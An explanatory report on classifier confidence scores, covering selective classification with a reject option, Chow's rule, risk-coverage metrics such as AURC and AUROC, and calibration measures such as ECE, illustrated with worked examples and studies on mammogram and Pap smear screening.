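# Classifier confidence scores: whether they behave like probabilities, and how well they tell which predictions to reject

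## What is a confidence score, and what does it mean to reject a prediction?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most trained classifiers also return a number, called the confidence score. This score is often not an accurate probability, although people tend to read it as one and expect labels with a score of 0.9 to be right nine times in ten. A system can also use the score to decide which labels to reject. It keeps the labels with high scores and withholds the rest, handing those inputs to someone else. The inaccuracy may not matter much for this use, because it is enough that wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones.

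RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of the idea on past breast cancer screening examinations. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands had an AI model estimate the probability of malignancy for each of 41,469 mammograms, and how uncertain that probability was. Verboom wanted the uncertainty estimate because deep networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone does not always show how reliable it is. The researchers set thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The scheme accepted the model's verdict when uncertainty was low and left all other examinations to two radiologists, the standard procedure. It accepted the model's verdict for 38% of the examinations and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations,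 compared with 6.7 when radiologists read them all.

Three women in the study had cancers that the model on its own would have passed as normal. For two of them, aged 67 and 63, the uncertainty values were 0.86 and 0.98, high enough to send both examinations to the radiologists. For the third, aged 52, the uncertainty was 0.57, which counted as certain, so under the scheme no radiologist would have looked at her examination. A stricter threshold would have caught this case too, but it would also have sent the radiologists more examinations that the model had read correctly.

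### Posteriors, scores and the threshold

Suppose 70% of all the cells a laboratory could ever examine with exactly the same measurements x are abnormal. Then the true posterior of the class "abnormal" given x is 0.7. This is a property of the data and does not depend on any classifier. The lowest error rate that a classifier using only x can achieve on these cells is 30%, by labeling them all abnormal.

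Nobody knows the true posterior outside artificial data, so a trained model supplies an estimated posterior, which is an estimate of the probability of each class. A neural network usually computes it with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each of the network's raw outputs (the logits) and divides each result by their sum, giving positive numbers that sum to one. For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the confidence score that most work on deep networks starts from. The softmax formula ensures that the outputs have the form of probabilities, but not that they are correct.

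Some scores do not even have the form. A prototype classifier stores a few typical examples of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, use for such classifiers the relative similarity,

RelSim(x) = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺),

where d⁺ is the distance from the input to the nearest prototype and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of a different class. An input at distance 1 from its own prototype and 3 from the nearest rival has a RelSim of 0.5. That does not mean that the label has an even chance of being right.

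Any function r(x) that takes higher values for more certain predictions can serve as a certainty measure. An uncertainty measure, such as the one in the mammogram study, also works if its sign is flipped. To use the measure, we choose a threshold θ and reject the prediction if r(x) < θ. Fischer and colleagues write Bayes(x) for the largest true posterior, which Chow proved to be the ideal measure, and Conf(x) for the largest estimated posterior, which is commonly used instead. For rejected inputs, Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, mentions deferring to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collecting more data.

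The idea of rejecting a prediction comes from early work on machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognizing badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The name "selective classification" came later, when El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted it for what others had called classification with a reject option.

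### Coverage and accuracy in ten predictions

Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the rule accepts. Selective accuracy is the share of accepted predictions that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong, so the two add up to one. The following invented example lists ten predictions in order of their scores to show how these measures change.

| Rank | Score r(x) | Prediction |
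|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | right |
| 3 | 0.95 | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.88 | right |
| 6 | 0.81 | right |
| 7 | 0.74 | right |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.58 | right |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong |

With θ = 0.50, the rule accepts all ten predictions, so coverage is 100% and accuracy is 7/10, or 70%. With θ = 0.70, it accepts seven predictions, six of them right, so coverage is 70% and accuracy is 6/7, or about 86%. With θ = 0.94, it accepts only the top three, so coverage is 30%, and accuracy is 100%. These are three points on the accuracy-reject curve, which plots selective accuracy against coverage as the threshold changes. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage instead.

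At θ = 0.70 the rule rejects three predictions. Two are wrong, and Fischer and colleagues call these true rejects. The third, with a score of 0.58, is correct, so it is a false reject. A perfect measure would produce no false rejects until it had rejected every wrong prediction. The measure in the table falls short of this, mostly because one wrong prediction has a score of 0.92, and any threshold high enough to reject it also rejects four correct predictions.

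The curve also doesn't have to improve at every step. Raising θ from 0.70 to 0.85 rejects two more predictions, both correct, so accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) note in *Soft Dice Confidence* that rejecting more predictions usually lowers the risk, but not always. When the rule accepts nothing, accuracy is zero divided by zero. Fischer and colleagues count it as 1, while Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, leaves the risk undefined rather than reporting it as zero. This seems safer, because a system that never answers shouldn't get a perfect score.

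### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare many certainty measures want a single figure for each. One such figure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Gogulapati computes it by sorting the predictions from most to least certain, taking the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on to the end, and averaging these rates. For the table, the rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10, and their mean is 0.153. If the three errors had been ranked last, the AURC would have been 0.065. A random order would give 0.30 on average, which is the classifier's overall error rate.

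The other common figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this setting it is the chance that a correct prediction, picked at random, has a higher score than a wrong one picked at random. The table has seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Three correct predictions score above the error at 0.92, six above the error at 0.66, and all seven above the error at 0.52. That is 16 pairs out of 21, an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect order. (Medical papers more often report the same quantity for a different pair, a sick patient and a healthy one. It then measures how well the model separates the classes and not how well it separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.)

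AUROC depends only on the ranking, but AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, as Borges and colleagues note, and the effect can be large. Suppose a second classifier makes only one error in ten predictions, at rank 6. Its AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Its AURC is 0.065, the same to three decimals as that of the first classifier with its errors in perfect order. AURC alone therefore cannot distinguish a good classifier with a nearly useless certainty measure from a mediocre classifier with an ideal one. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing a complete system cares about the errors that get through, so accuracy should count. A comparison of certainty measures, however, should hold the classifier fixed.

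Even then the two figures can disagree, because they weight errors differently. In a list of ten, moving an error up from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1 to the AURC, while moving one up from rank 10 to rank 9 adds about 0.011. Either move lowers the AUROC by the same amount, because it puts one more pair of correct and incorrect predictions in the wrong order. AURC therefore gives much more weight to errors near the top of the list, which no reasonable threshold removes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) raises a related objection to AUROC, that a method can improve it without improving the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

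### Calibration and ranking

Calibration depends on the values of the scores, not just their order, which is all we have used so far. Scores are calibrated if they match the accuracy at each level, so that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between score and accuracy. The scores in the table average 0.80, but 70% of the predictions are right, so the scores are too high overall.

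Subtracting 0.10 from every score lowers the mean to 0.70, which matches the accuracy and removes the overall excess. The order of the predictions stays the same, so AURC and AUROC do not change, and if the thresholds are also lowered by 0.10, the rule accepts and rejects the same predictions as before. If all ten predictions instead had a score of 0.70, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for the ten as a group, since seven are right. They would also be useless for rejection, because any threshold would keep all of the predictions or none. AUROC would be 0.5, and AURC would be 0.30 if one averages over the possible orders of tied predictions, as Gogulapati does.

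In practice, too, one classifier can be worse calibrated than another but better at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two neural networks to sort 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal, with the aim of referring doubtful cells to a specialist. They then compared the better network with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of both. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (96.6% against 97.3%). The ensemble was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.025, but its AURC was half as large, 0.0022 against 0.0045. When all the test predictions were pooled and accepted in order of confidence, 72.8% of the ensemble's labels could be accepted before the first error, against 18.3% for the single network.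 Albzour and Lam explain that averaging pulls the scores towards the middle of the range, which hurts calibration, but also lowers the scores of confident mistakes that only one of the networks makes.

The dataset is small, and the coverage before the first error is a fragile statistic because it depends on the position of one prediction. The lower AURC is better supported because it appeared in all five splits into training and test data. But AURC weights all errors equally, which a screening clinic would not do. The ensemble made fewer errors in total but missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10.

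### Ambiguous inputs and outliers

A prediction can be worth rejecting for two different reasons. The input may be ambiguous, meaning that it lies where the classes overlap. For example, some cells with the same measurements are normal and others are not. Or the input may be an outlier, unlike anything in the training data.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when classes truly overlap, or when the model is too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes separated by a curve. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection deals with outliers, which can come from a broken sensor, a change in the population over time, an image doctored to fool the classifier, or a situation that the training set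 happened not to include. Training on examples of the missing kind would help with outliers, if one could get them.

The difference matters for the choice of r(x). A low maximum posterior is a natural sign of ambiguity, because the probability is spread over several classes. It is a much less dependable sign of an outlier. A network trained only on cats and dogs must assign the two classes probabilities that sum to one, even when the picture shows a lorry, and it may well give one of them 0.95. Measuring how far the input lies from the training data is a more direct way to detect outliers, and a filter placed in front of the classifier can do this without using the classifier's output. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that such filters typically serve only for novelty rejection, while a rejector that uses the classifier's output can also detect ambiguity but is only as good as its confidence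 score.

RelSim is low in both cases. An input at distance 2 from each of two rival prototypes has a RelSim of 0. An input far from both, at distances 50 and 52, has a RelSim of about 0.02. Both values fall below any sensible threshold, but you can't tell from the value which problem caused the rejection.

One can also use separate scores for likely errors and outliers, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to this two-score setup, for test sets that contain both kinds of input. At each level of coverage, the extended metric takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves. Under this metric, two scores can therefore never do worse than one, and the result is an optimistic bound on what users would get if they had to fix the thresholds in advance.

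## Why is the true class probability the ideal score for rejection?

Suppose that a wrong label costs c_e, a rejection costs c_r and a correct label costs nothing. Suppose also that we know the true posteriors and that the classifier always picks the most probable class, which makes it what statisticians call the Bayes classifier. If an input has maximum posterior p, its label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting the label costs c_e(1 − p) on average. Rejecting it costs c_r. Rejection is therefore cheaper when c_e(1 − p) > c_r, which is the same as

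p < 1 − c_r/c_e.

Under Chow's rule, the probability threshold for rejection depends only on the ratio of the cost of a rejection to the cost of an error. If a rejection costs a quarter as much as an error, the threshold is 0.75.

The following invented example has four equally common types of input. An error costs 4 and a rejection costs 1.

| Maximum posterior p | Average cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper choice |
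|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 1 | accept |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | accept |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1 | reject |
| 0.55 | 1.80 | 1 | reject |

Accepting every input gives an average loss of 0.86, the mean of the second column. Chow's rule accepts the first two types and rejects the others, which gives an average loss of (0.04 + 0.40 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.61. No policy using the same measurements can do better, because the rule makes the choice with the lower expected loss for each type.

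If the loss for a rejection is high enough, the rule never rejects anything. With two classes, the maximum posterior is at least 0.5, so rejecting never helps once the loss for a rejection is at least half the loss for an error. With K classes, the maximum posterior can be as low as 1/K, so the limit rises to 1 − 1/K of the loss for an error.

The maximum posterior is the right quantity here only because all errors cost the same. Chow's 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, allows a different cost for each kind of mistake. Chow's example is that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The general rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, whether that is a label or rejection. Suppose that calling an abnormal cell normal costs 10, calling a normal cell abnormal costs 1, and a rejection costs 0.5.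 Two cells with the same maximum posterior, 0.90, can then require different decisions. A cell that is abnormal with probability 0.90 should be labeled abnormal, at an expected cost of 0.10. A cell that is normal with probability 0.90 should go to a specialist, because either label would have an expected cost of at least 0.90. The rest of this section assumes equal error costs, as most of the literature does.

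### Without costs

Often nobody can say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, mention cases where the two are measured in different physical units, such as hours of a specialist's time and harm to a patient. *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets* (2015) also objects that setting a penalty for each gives no direct control over how many inputs the system rejects. A clinic whose specialists can review 200 cases a day may care more about that number than about the average penalty.

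The maximum posterior is still the ideal score if we fix the coverage instead. Suppose a rule accepts some inputs with p = 0.70 and rejects equally many with p = 0.90. Swapping the two groups keeps the coverage the same but lowers the error rate among the inputs accepted from them from 30% to 10%. The same kind of swap improves any rule that accepts an input while rejecting one with a higher p, so accepting the inputs with the highest p gives the lowest selective risk at that coverage. In the example, accepting the top two types gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 5.5%. Replacing the second type with the third would raise the risk to 15.5%.

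Rejection has diminishing returns for the same reason. The classifier would have been wrong on 45% of the first quarter of inputs that the ideal rule rejects, 30% of the next quarter and 10% of the one after that.

The swap argument needs one refinement when many inputs share the same p. To reach exactly 60% coverage in the example, the rule has to accept the top two types and a random two fifths of the third. Franc and colleagues include this random choice in their general solution. With continuous measurements, exact ties usually have probability zero, so an ordinary threshold is enough.

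Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the goal. The first is to minimize the average cost, as Chow did. The second is to maximize coverage while keeping selective risk within a limit, and the third is to minimize selective risk while keeping coverage above a minimum. They credit the second and third to Pietraszek (2005), who solved them for two classes and a particular family of rules. Franc and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, all three goals can be met by using the Bayes classifier and accepting inputs in order of increasing expected loss up to a threshold, with only the threshold differing between goals. Franc and Prusa had earlier worked out which rejection cost corresponds to a given risk limit in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*.

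The best rule can accept inputs whose chance of error is above the risk limit, because the limit applies to the average over all accepted labels. Suppose the limit in the example is a selective risk of 10%. Labels for the top two types are wrong only 5.5% of the time, which leaves room for some riskier inputs. The best rule therefore accepts 45% of the third type, although each of those labels has a 30% chance of being wrong. This brings the average risk to exactly 10% and the coverage to 61%. A rule that rejected every input with more than a 10% chance of error would cover only 50%. Whether the extra coverage is welcome depends on whether the limit is meant to hold for patients on average or for every patient.

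### The likelihood-ratio form

The theory of hypothesis testing leads to the same ordering. A hypothesis test uses an observation to decide between two explanations of it. In *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), the two explanations are that the classifier's label is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs x among correctly labelled cases, and p_w(x) their density among wrongly labelled ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, of all the rules with the same rate of false rejects, the one that compares the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) with a threshold accepts the fewest wrong labels.

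The link with Chow's rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Write q(x) for the probability that the label given to x is right, and a for the classifier's overall accuracy. Then

p_c(x)/p_w(x) = [q(x)/(1 − q(x))] × [(1 − a)/a].

The second factor is the same for every input, so the ratio increases with q(x). In the example, the overall accuracy is 78.5%. The type with a posterior of 0.90 makes up 28.7% of all correct labels and 11.6% of all wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratios for the four types are 27, 2.5, 0.64 and 0.33, in the same order as their posteriors. Using Chow's form requires estimating the probability of a correct label for each input, whereas using the ratio requires only comparing where correct and wrong labels tend to occur. Heng and Soh use the ratio to build scores from distances to training examples.

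*Constrained Binary Decision Making* treats the lemma and the results on selective classification as part of one family of problems, where the goal is to find the best yes-or-no decisions under constraints.

### When the classifier itself is imperfect

So far the classifier has always picked the most probable class, so q(x) has equaled the maximum posterior p. Real classifiers sometimes pick a less probable class, and then q(x) is lower than p. If 70% of cells with certain measurements are abnormal and the classifier calls them normal, p is 0.70 but the label is right with probability q(x) = 0.30.

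The swap argument works for any fixed classifier, not only the best possible one, if p is replaced by q(x), the probability that the classifier's own prediction is right. Franc and colleagues prove the corresponding result for limits on risk and on coverage. With the same replacement, Chow's cost calculation gives the rule of rejecting if q(x) < 1 − c_r/c_e. The ideal certainty measure for a given classifier is therefore q(x).

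The difference can be large. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier always predicts the less probable label for the second type in the example, so it is right for only 10% of those inputs. Sorting by the true maximum posterior still ranks this type second, so the selective risk at 50% coverage is (0.01 + 0.90)/2, or 45.5%. Sorting by q(x) accepts the first and third types instead, with a risk of 15.5%.

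Anyone who knew the true posteriors would correct the labels rather than reject them. But researchers do know the posteriors of artificial data, and they use them to see how close a practical measure comes to the ideal. It then matters which classifier the ideal applies to. Fischer and colleagues describe Chow's rule as a baseline for this comparison and cite a proof that it bounds the trade-off between errors and rejections that any other measure can reach. The bound holds for the Bayes classifier combined with its own maximum posterior. For a different classifier, Bayes(x) is the best possible measure only to the extent that the classifier picks the most probable class or makes errors that leave the order intact.

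### What the order can and cannot do

A rule that accepts the top 50% of inputs depends only on how the scores rank them. Replacing q(x) with any strictly increasing function of q(x), such as its logarithm or cube, therefore leaves the accuracy-reject curve unchanged. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if inputs with lower expected loss always get lower scores. Such a score is enough to build the best rule for each of their three goals, as long as the threshold is adjusted to match.

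The scores' actual values matter when setting the threshold. Cubing the posteriors in the example gives 0.97, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.17. The order is the same, but a threshold of 0.75 now rejects the second type as well, and the average cost rises from 0.61 to 0.76. The correct threshold for the cubed scores is 0.75³, or 0.42. Someone who doesn't know the scores were cubed can't work this out from the costs and would need labelled data to find it. A score that is not a probability can therefore be ideal for drawing the curve but useless for applying Chow's formula directly.

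Heng and Soh use the same fact to prove that the MSP, the usual score of a neural network, is optimal if, for every input, it equals the probability that the predicted label is right. This condition is much stronger than calibration, which only concerns groups of predictions. The ten predictions that all scored 0.70 in the previous section would fail it unless their inputs were equally hard. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the cube of an ideal score would rank predictions just as well. Heng and Soh also show that the gap between the two largest logits is optimal under the same condition if all the other classes together have a negligible probability. The gap is then approximately the logarithm of MSP/(1 − MSP), which rises whenever the MSP does.

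Since a score only needs to put predictions in the right order, one can also try to learn that order without estimating class probabilities. Franc and colleagues propose two ways to do this for a classifier that is already trained and whose inner workings may be unknown. The first takes labelled examples, records the classifier's loss on each (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), and fits a function that predicts this loss from the input. If the fit is judged by squared error, the best possible function is the true probability of error.

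The second method trains the score to put wrong predictions last. For each wrong prediction, it counts the predictions ranked as no more certain, including that one. It then adds up the counts and divides by the square of the number of predictions. In the previous section's list of ten predictions, the errors were at ranks 4, 8 and 10, so the counts are 7, 3 and 1 and the result is 0.11. Franc and colleagues present this quantity as a stand-in for AURC, which was 0.153 for the same list, because a smoothed version of it is easier to minimize. However, for a fixed classifier with equal error costs and no tied scores, it is equivalent to AUROC. Five of the total of 11 come from pairs in which a wrong prediction ranks above a correct one, and the other six depend only on the number of errors.

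Franc and colleagues prove that both methods find a proper score when the data distribution is known and the methods can choose any function. Neither condition holds in their experiments on real data, but scores learned by the second method still consistently beat common baselines and did about as well as the best methods designed for particular kinds of model.

### Using estimated posteriors

The simplest way to apply Chow's rule in practice is to replace the true posteriors with estimates. This is called a plug-in rule, and the most familiar example compares the MSP with 1 − c_r/c_e. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show for two classes that the average cost of such a rule approaches that of the ideal rule at a speed that depends on how well the estimate matches the true posterior and on how the true posterior behaves near the thresholds.

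Let t be Chow's threshold, and keep the classifier's labels fixed. If the rule wrongly accepts or rejects an input, the extra cost is c_e × |q(x) − t|. For the third type in the example, q is 0.70 and t is 0.75. An estimate of 0.80 leads the rule to accept the label at an average cost of 1.20 instead of rejecting it at a cost of 1, and the extra 0.20 is 4 × 0.05. The rule makes this mistake only when the estimate and the true value lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the extra cost cannot exceed c_e times the error in the estimate. As the average error of the estimates approaches zero, so does the average extra cost. Rough estimates are enough for inputs far from the threshold, so a problem is easier when few inputs lie near it.

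Franc and colleagues extend the plug-in idea to limits on risk and coverage, since their solutions show how to use the posteriors once they are available. All these results assume that the estimates are good or become good with more data. They don't establish that a particular network trained on a particular dataset has good estimates.

Fukunaga and Kessell's *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (1972) showed that estimated posteriors can be too optimistic even when the model has the correct form. By Chow's theory, if the posteriors are right, the error rate is the average of 1 − p, so it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. With the true posteriors, this estimate varies less from sample to sample than a count of actual errors. The theory also predicts how many inputs the rule should reject at each threshold, and Fukunaga and Kessell proposed testing a model by comparing the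 predicted and observed numbers. But when they simulated normally distributed data and estimated the distributions' parameters from samples, the error rate calculated from the rejection rates was lower than the classifier's actual error rate. How well the method worked depended on the number of samples relative to the number of measurements.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. Separate thresholds can help, for example, when a model's estimates are 0.15 too high whenever it predicts "forest" and correct whenever it predicts "water". The order within each class is right, but a forest label with a true probability of 0.70 scores 0.85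 and ranks above a water label with a true probability of 0.80. Setting the forest threshold 0.15 higher than the water threshold corrects this, which no single threshold can do.

### When the data change

Chow's rule also assumes that future inputs are like those whose probabilities we know. This assumption can fail in two ways, one more harmful than the other.

The mix of inputs may change while the probability of a correct label for each type stays the same. In the example, suppose that the two easy types shrink from 25% of inputs each to 10%, and the two hard types grow to 40% each. The ideal order does not change, and neither does Chow's threshold of 0.75, which depends only on the costs. But the rule designed for a selective risk of 10% accepts 45% of the third type, which is hard. Inputs of this type now make up a much larger share of those accepted, so the selective risk rises to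 17%. Someone who had set a limit on risk or coverage would have to choose the threshold again.

The probabilities themselves may also change, and the old scores can then rank predictions in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier calls one cell normal with a 70% chance of being right, and another abnormal with a 60% chance. If the disease becomes more common, so that the odds of any cell being abnormal rise fourfold, the "normal" label is right only 37% of the time and the "abnormal" label 86%. The "normal" label used to be the safer one to accept, but it is now much riskier than the "abnormal" one.

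The likelihood-ratio form has the same problem, because an estimate of the ratio made from the old data may not be the ideal score after the data change. The true ratio remains ideal, since Heng and Soh define p_c and p_w over all the inputs that the classifier meets, including any that differ from the training data.

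## Do trained classifiers' scores match how often they are right?

Trained classifiers' scores often don't match how often they are right, and the error depends on the kind of classifier. A support vector machine's output is not a probability. Naive Bayes tends to give scores that are too extreme, while random forests avoid extreme scores even where the data justify them. Logistic regression's scores are usually close to accurate. Among neural networks, the small ones of the early 2000s had accurate scores, the large image networks of 2017 were overconfident (their scores were higher than their accuracy), and some newer ones are underconfident. A simple correction fitted to labelled examples not used in training usually removes most of the error, but only for inputs similar to those examples.

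### Margins, repeated evidence and votes

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It outputs a margin, which is positive on one side of the boundary, negative on the other, and larger in size further away. Training penalizes examples that lie on the wrong side or too close to the boundary and ignores the rest, so a margin of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Rescaling the margins to run from 0 to 1 doesn't fix this, because each rescaled value depends on the smallest and largest margins in the test set. If the margins run from −3 to 3, a margin of 1.5 becomes 0.75, but adding a single input with a margin of 9 changes that to 0.375.

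Naive Bayes calculates a posterior by assuming that the features of an input are independent within each class. Suppose that sick and healthy patients are equally common, and that fever is four times as common among the sick. The posterior of "sick" given a fever is then 0.80. If the records list the same temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, naive Bayes multiplies the two ratios and gets odds of 16 to 1, a posterior of 0.94. *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, shows naive Bayes pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1 in the same way on data with two redundant features.

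Double counting can also make the ranking wrong. A positive blood test that is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy is stronger evidence than a fever, but its posterior of 0.90 is lower than the 0.94 naive Bayes gives the fever by counting it twice.

A random forest has the opposite problem. It averages the outputs of many decision trees, each grown on a different sample of the data. If the right probability for an input is 0, the forest outputs 0 only when every tree does. Since no tree can output less than 0, any tree's mistake raises the average, and the forest might output 0.05 instead. This explanation comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), the standard early comparison of classifiers' scores.

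Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training cases for each. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and drew a reliability diagram, which plots the average prediction in each bin against the share of positive cases. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The points for SVMs and boosted trees (small trees added one after another, each correcting the errors so far) formed an S-shaped curve, because these methods push predictions towards the middle of the range. Naive Bayes gave the reverse shape. Logistic regression, neural networks and averages of ordinary decision trees stayed close to the diagonal.

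### Computing the expected calibration error

The ECE condenses a reliability diagram into one number. We sort N predictions into bins by score, take the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean score in bin b|.

Here is the calculation for the ten predictions listed at the start of the report, using five equal-width bins, two of which are empty.

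| Bin | Predictions | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.052 |

The ECE is 0.102 with five bins, 0.216 with ten, and 0.318 with bins so narrow that each prediction has its own. The choice of bins can therefore triple the ECE for the same predictions.

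Wide bins hide miscalibration because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out within a bin. Narrow bins inflate the measured error because they hold few predictions, and the accuracy of a few predictions differs from the true rate by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every prediction a score of 0.8, the expected gap between score and accuracy is about 0.10 with 10 predictions in the bin, 0.03 with 100, and 0.01 with 1,000. Many published differences between classifiers are no bigger than this chance error.

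The chance error also depends on accuracy, since the share of correct predictions varies most when it is near one half. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that whether the more accurate members of one family of image networks appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. ECE values from studies that use different bins therefore can't be compared precisely.

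ECE usually measures only the calibration of the predicted label's score. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, when the true posteriors are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Its top score is right, and its ECE would be zero if it only ever made errors in the other probabilities. Such errors don't harm rejection when all misclassifications are equally serious, but they can under Chow's general rule, which also uses the other probabilities.

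An average over many labels can also hide large errors. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) reports an overall calibration error of 3.2% for BERT, a pretrained text network, on hospital records that can each carry several labels. The error was 18.9% for frequent labels and 1.4% for rare ones. A rare label is absent from nearly every record, so a score near zero is nearly always right, and rare labels dominate the average.

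The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It covers all classes, but it reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate classifier can have a better Brier score despite being worse calibrated.

### Why training on the log loss doesn't guarantee calibration

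Most neural networks learn by minimizing the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In principle this should produce calibrated scores. If 70% of cells with certain measurements are abnormal and the network gives "abnormal" a probability of p, the average loss on these cells is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

If an input has a 70% chance of belonging to one of two classes, the expected log loss is smallest when the network gives that class a probability of 0.7, where the loss equals 0.61. Claiming 0.95 would raise it to 0.93. A network that minimized the average loss over all possible inputs would therefore output the true probability of each class given the input. But Minderer and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only with unlimited data. Real networks learn from a finite sample, and they may overfit it or be unable to represent the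 true probabilities.

Overfitting matters because a large network can label almost every training example correctly. After that, the training loss can fall further only if the correct labels' scores rise, and the simplest way to raise them is to make the logits bigger. The table shows the effect of multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by two and by three. The last column is for hypothetical new data on which the top label is right 70% of the time and the second class is right the rest of the time.

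| Logits | Top score | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.74 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

On training examples that the network already labels correctly, the loss drops from 0.41 to 0.05, so training pushes the network towards the bottom row. On new data the loss rises, but the error rate stays the same because the predicted label is the same in every row.

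*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network's probability estimates can get worse while its labels become more accurate. Late in the training of a 110-layer image network (a ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the log loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A ResNet of the same depth had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet, an older and less accurate five-layer design.

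Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider. It was higher with batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network to make training easier, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The weight decay result fits the account of growing logits, since large weights produce large logits. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration, and later evidence on image networks suggests that size alone does not cause it.

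Label smoothing directly limits the growth of the logits by replacing the training targets of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest with softer ones. With C classes and a smoothing strength λ, the true class gets 1 − λ + λ/C and every other class gets λ/C. For ten classes and λ = 0.05, these are 0.955 and 0.005. Matching a target of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap between the true class's logit and the others. Matching 0.955 requires a gap of only log(0.955/0.005), or about 5.3, and a larger gap increases the loss. However, λ is the same for easy and hard images. If the network is right 99% of the time, scores near 0.955 are too low.

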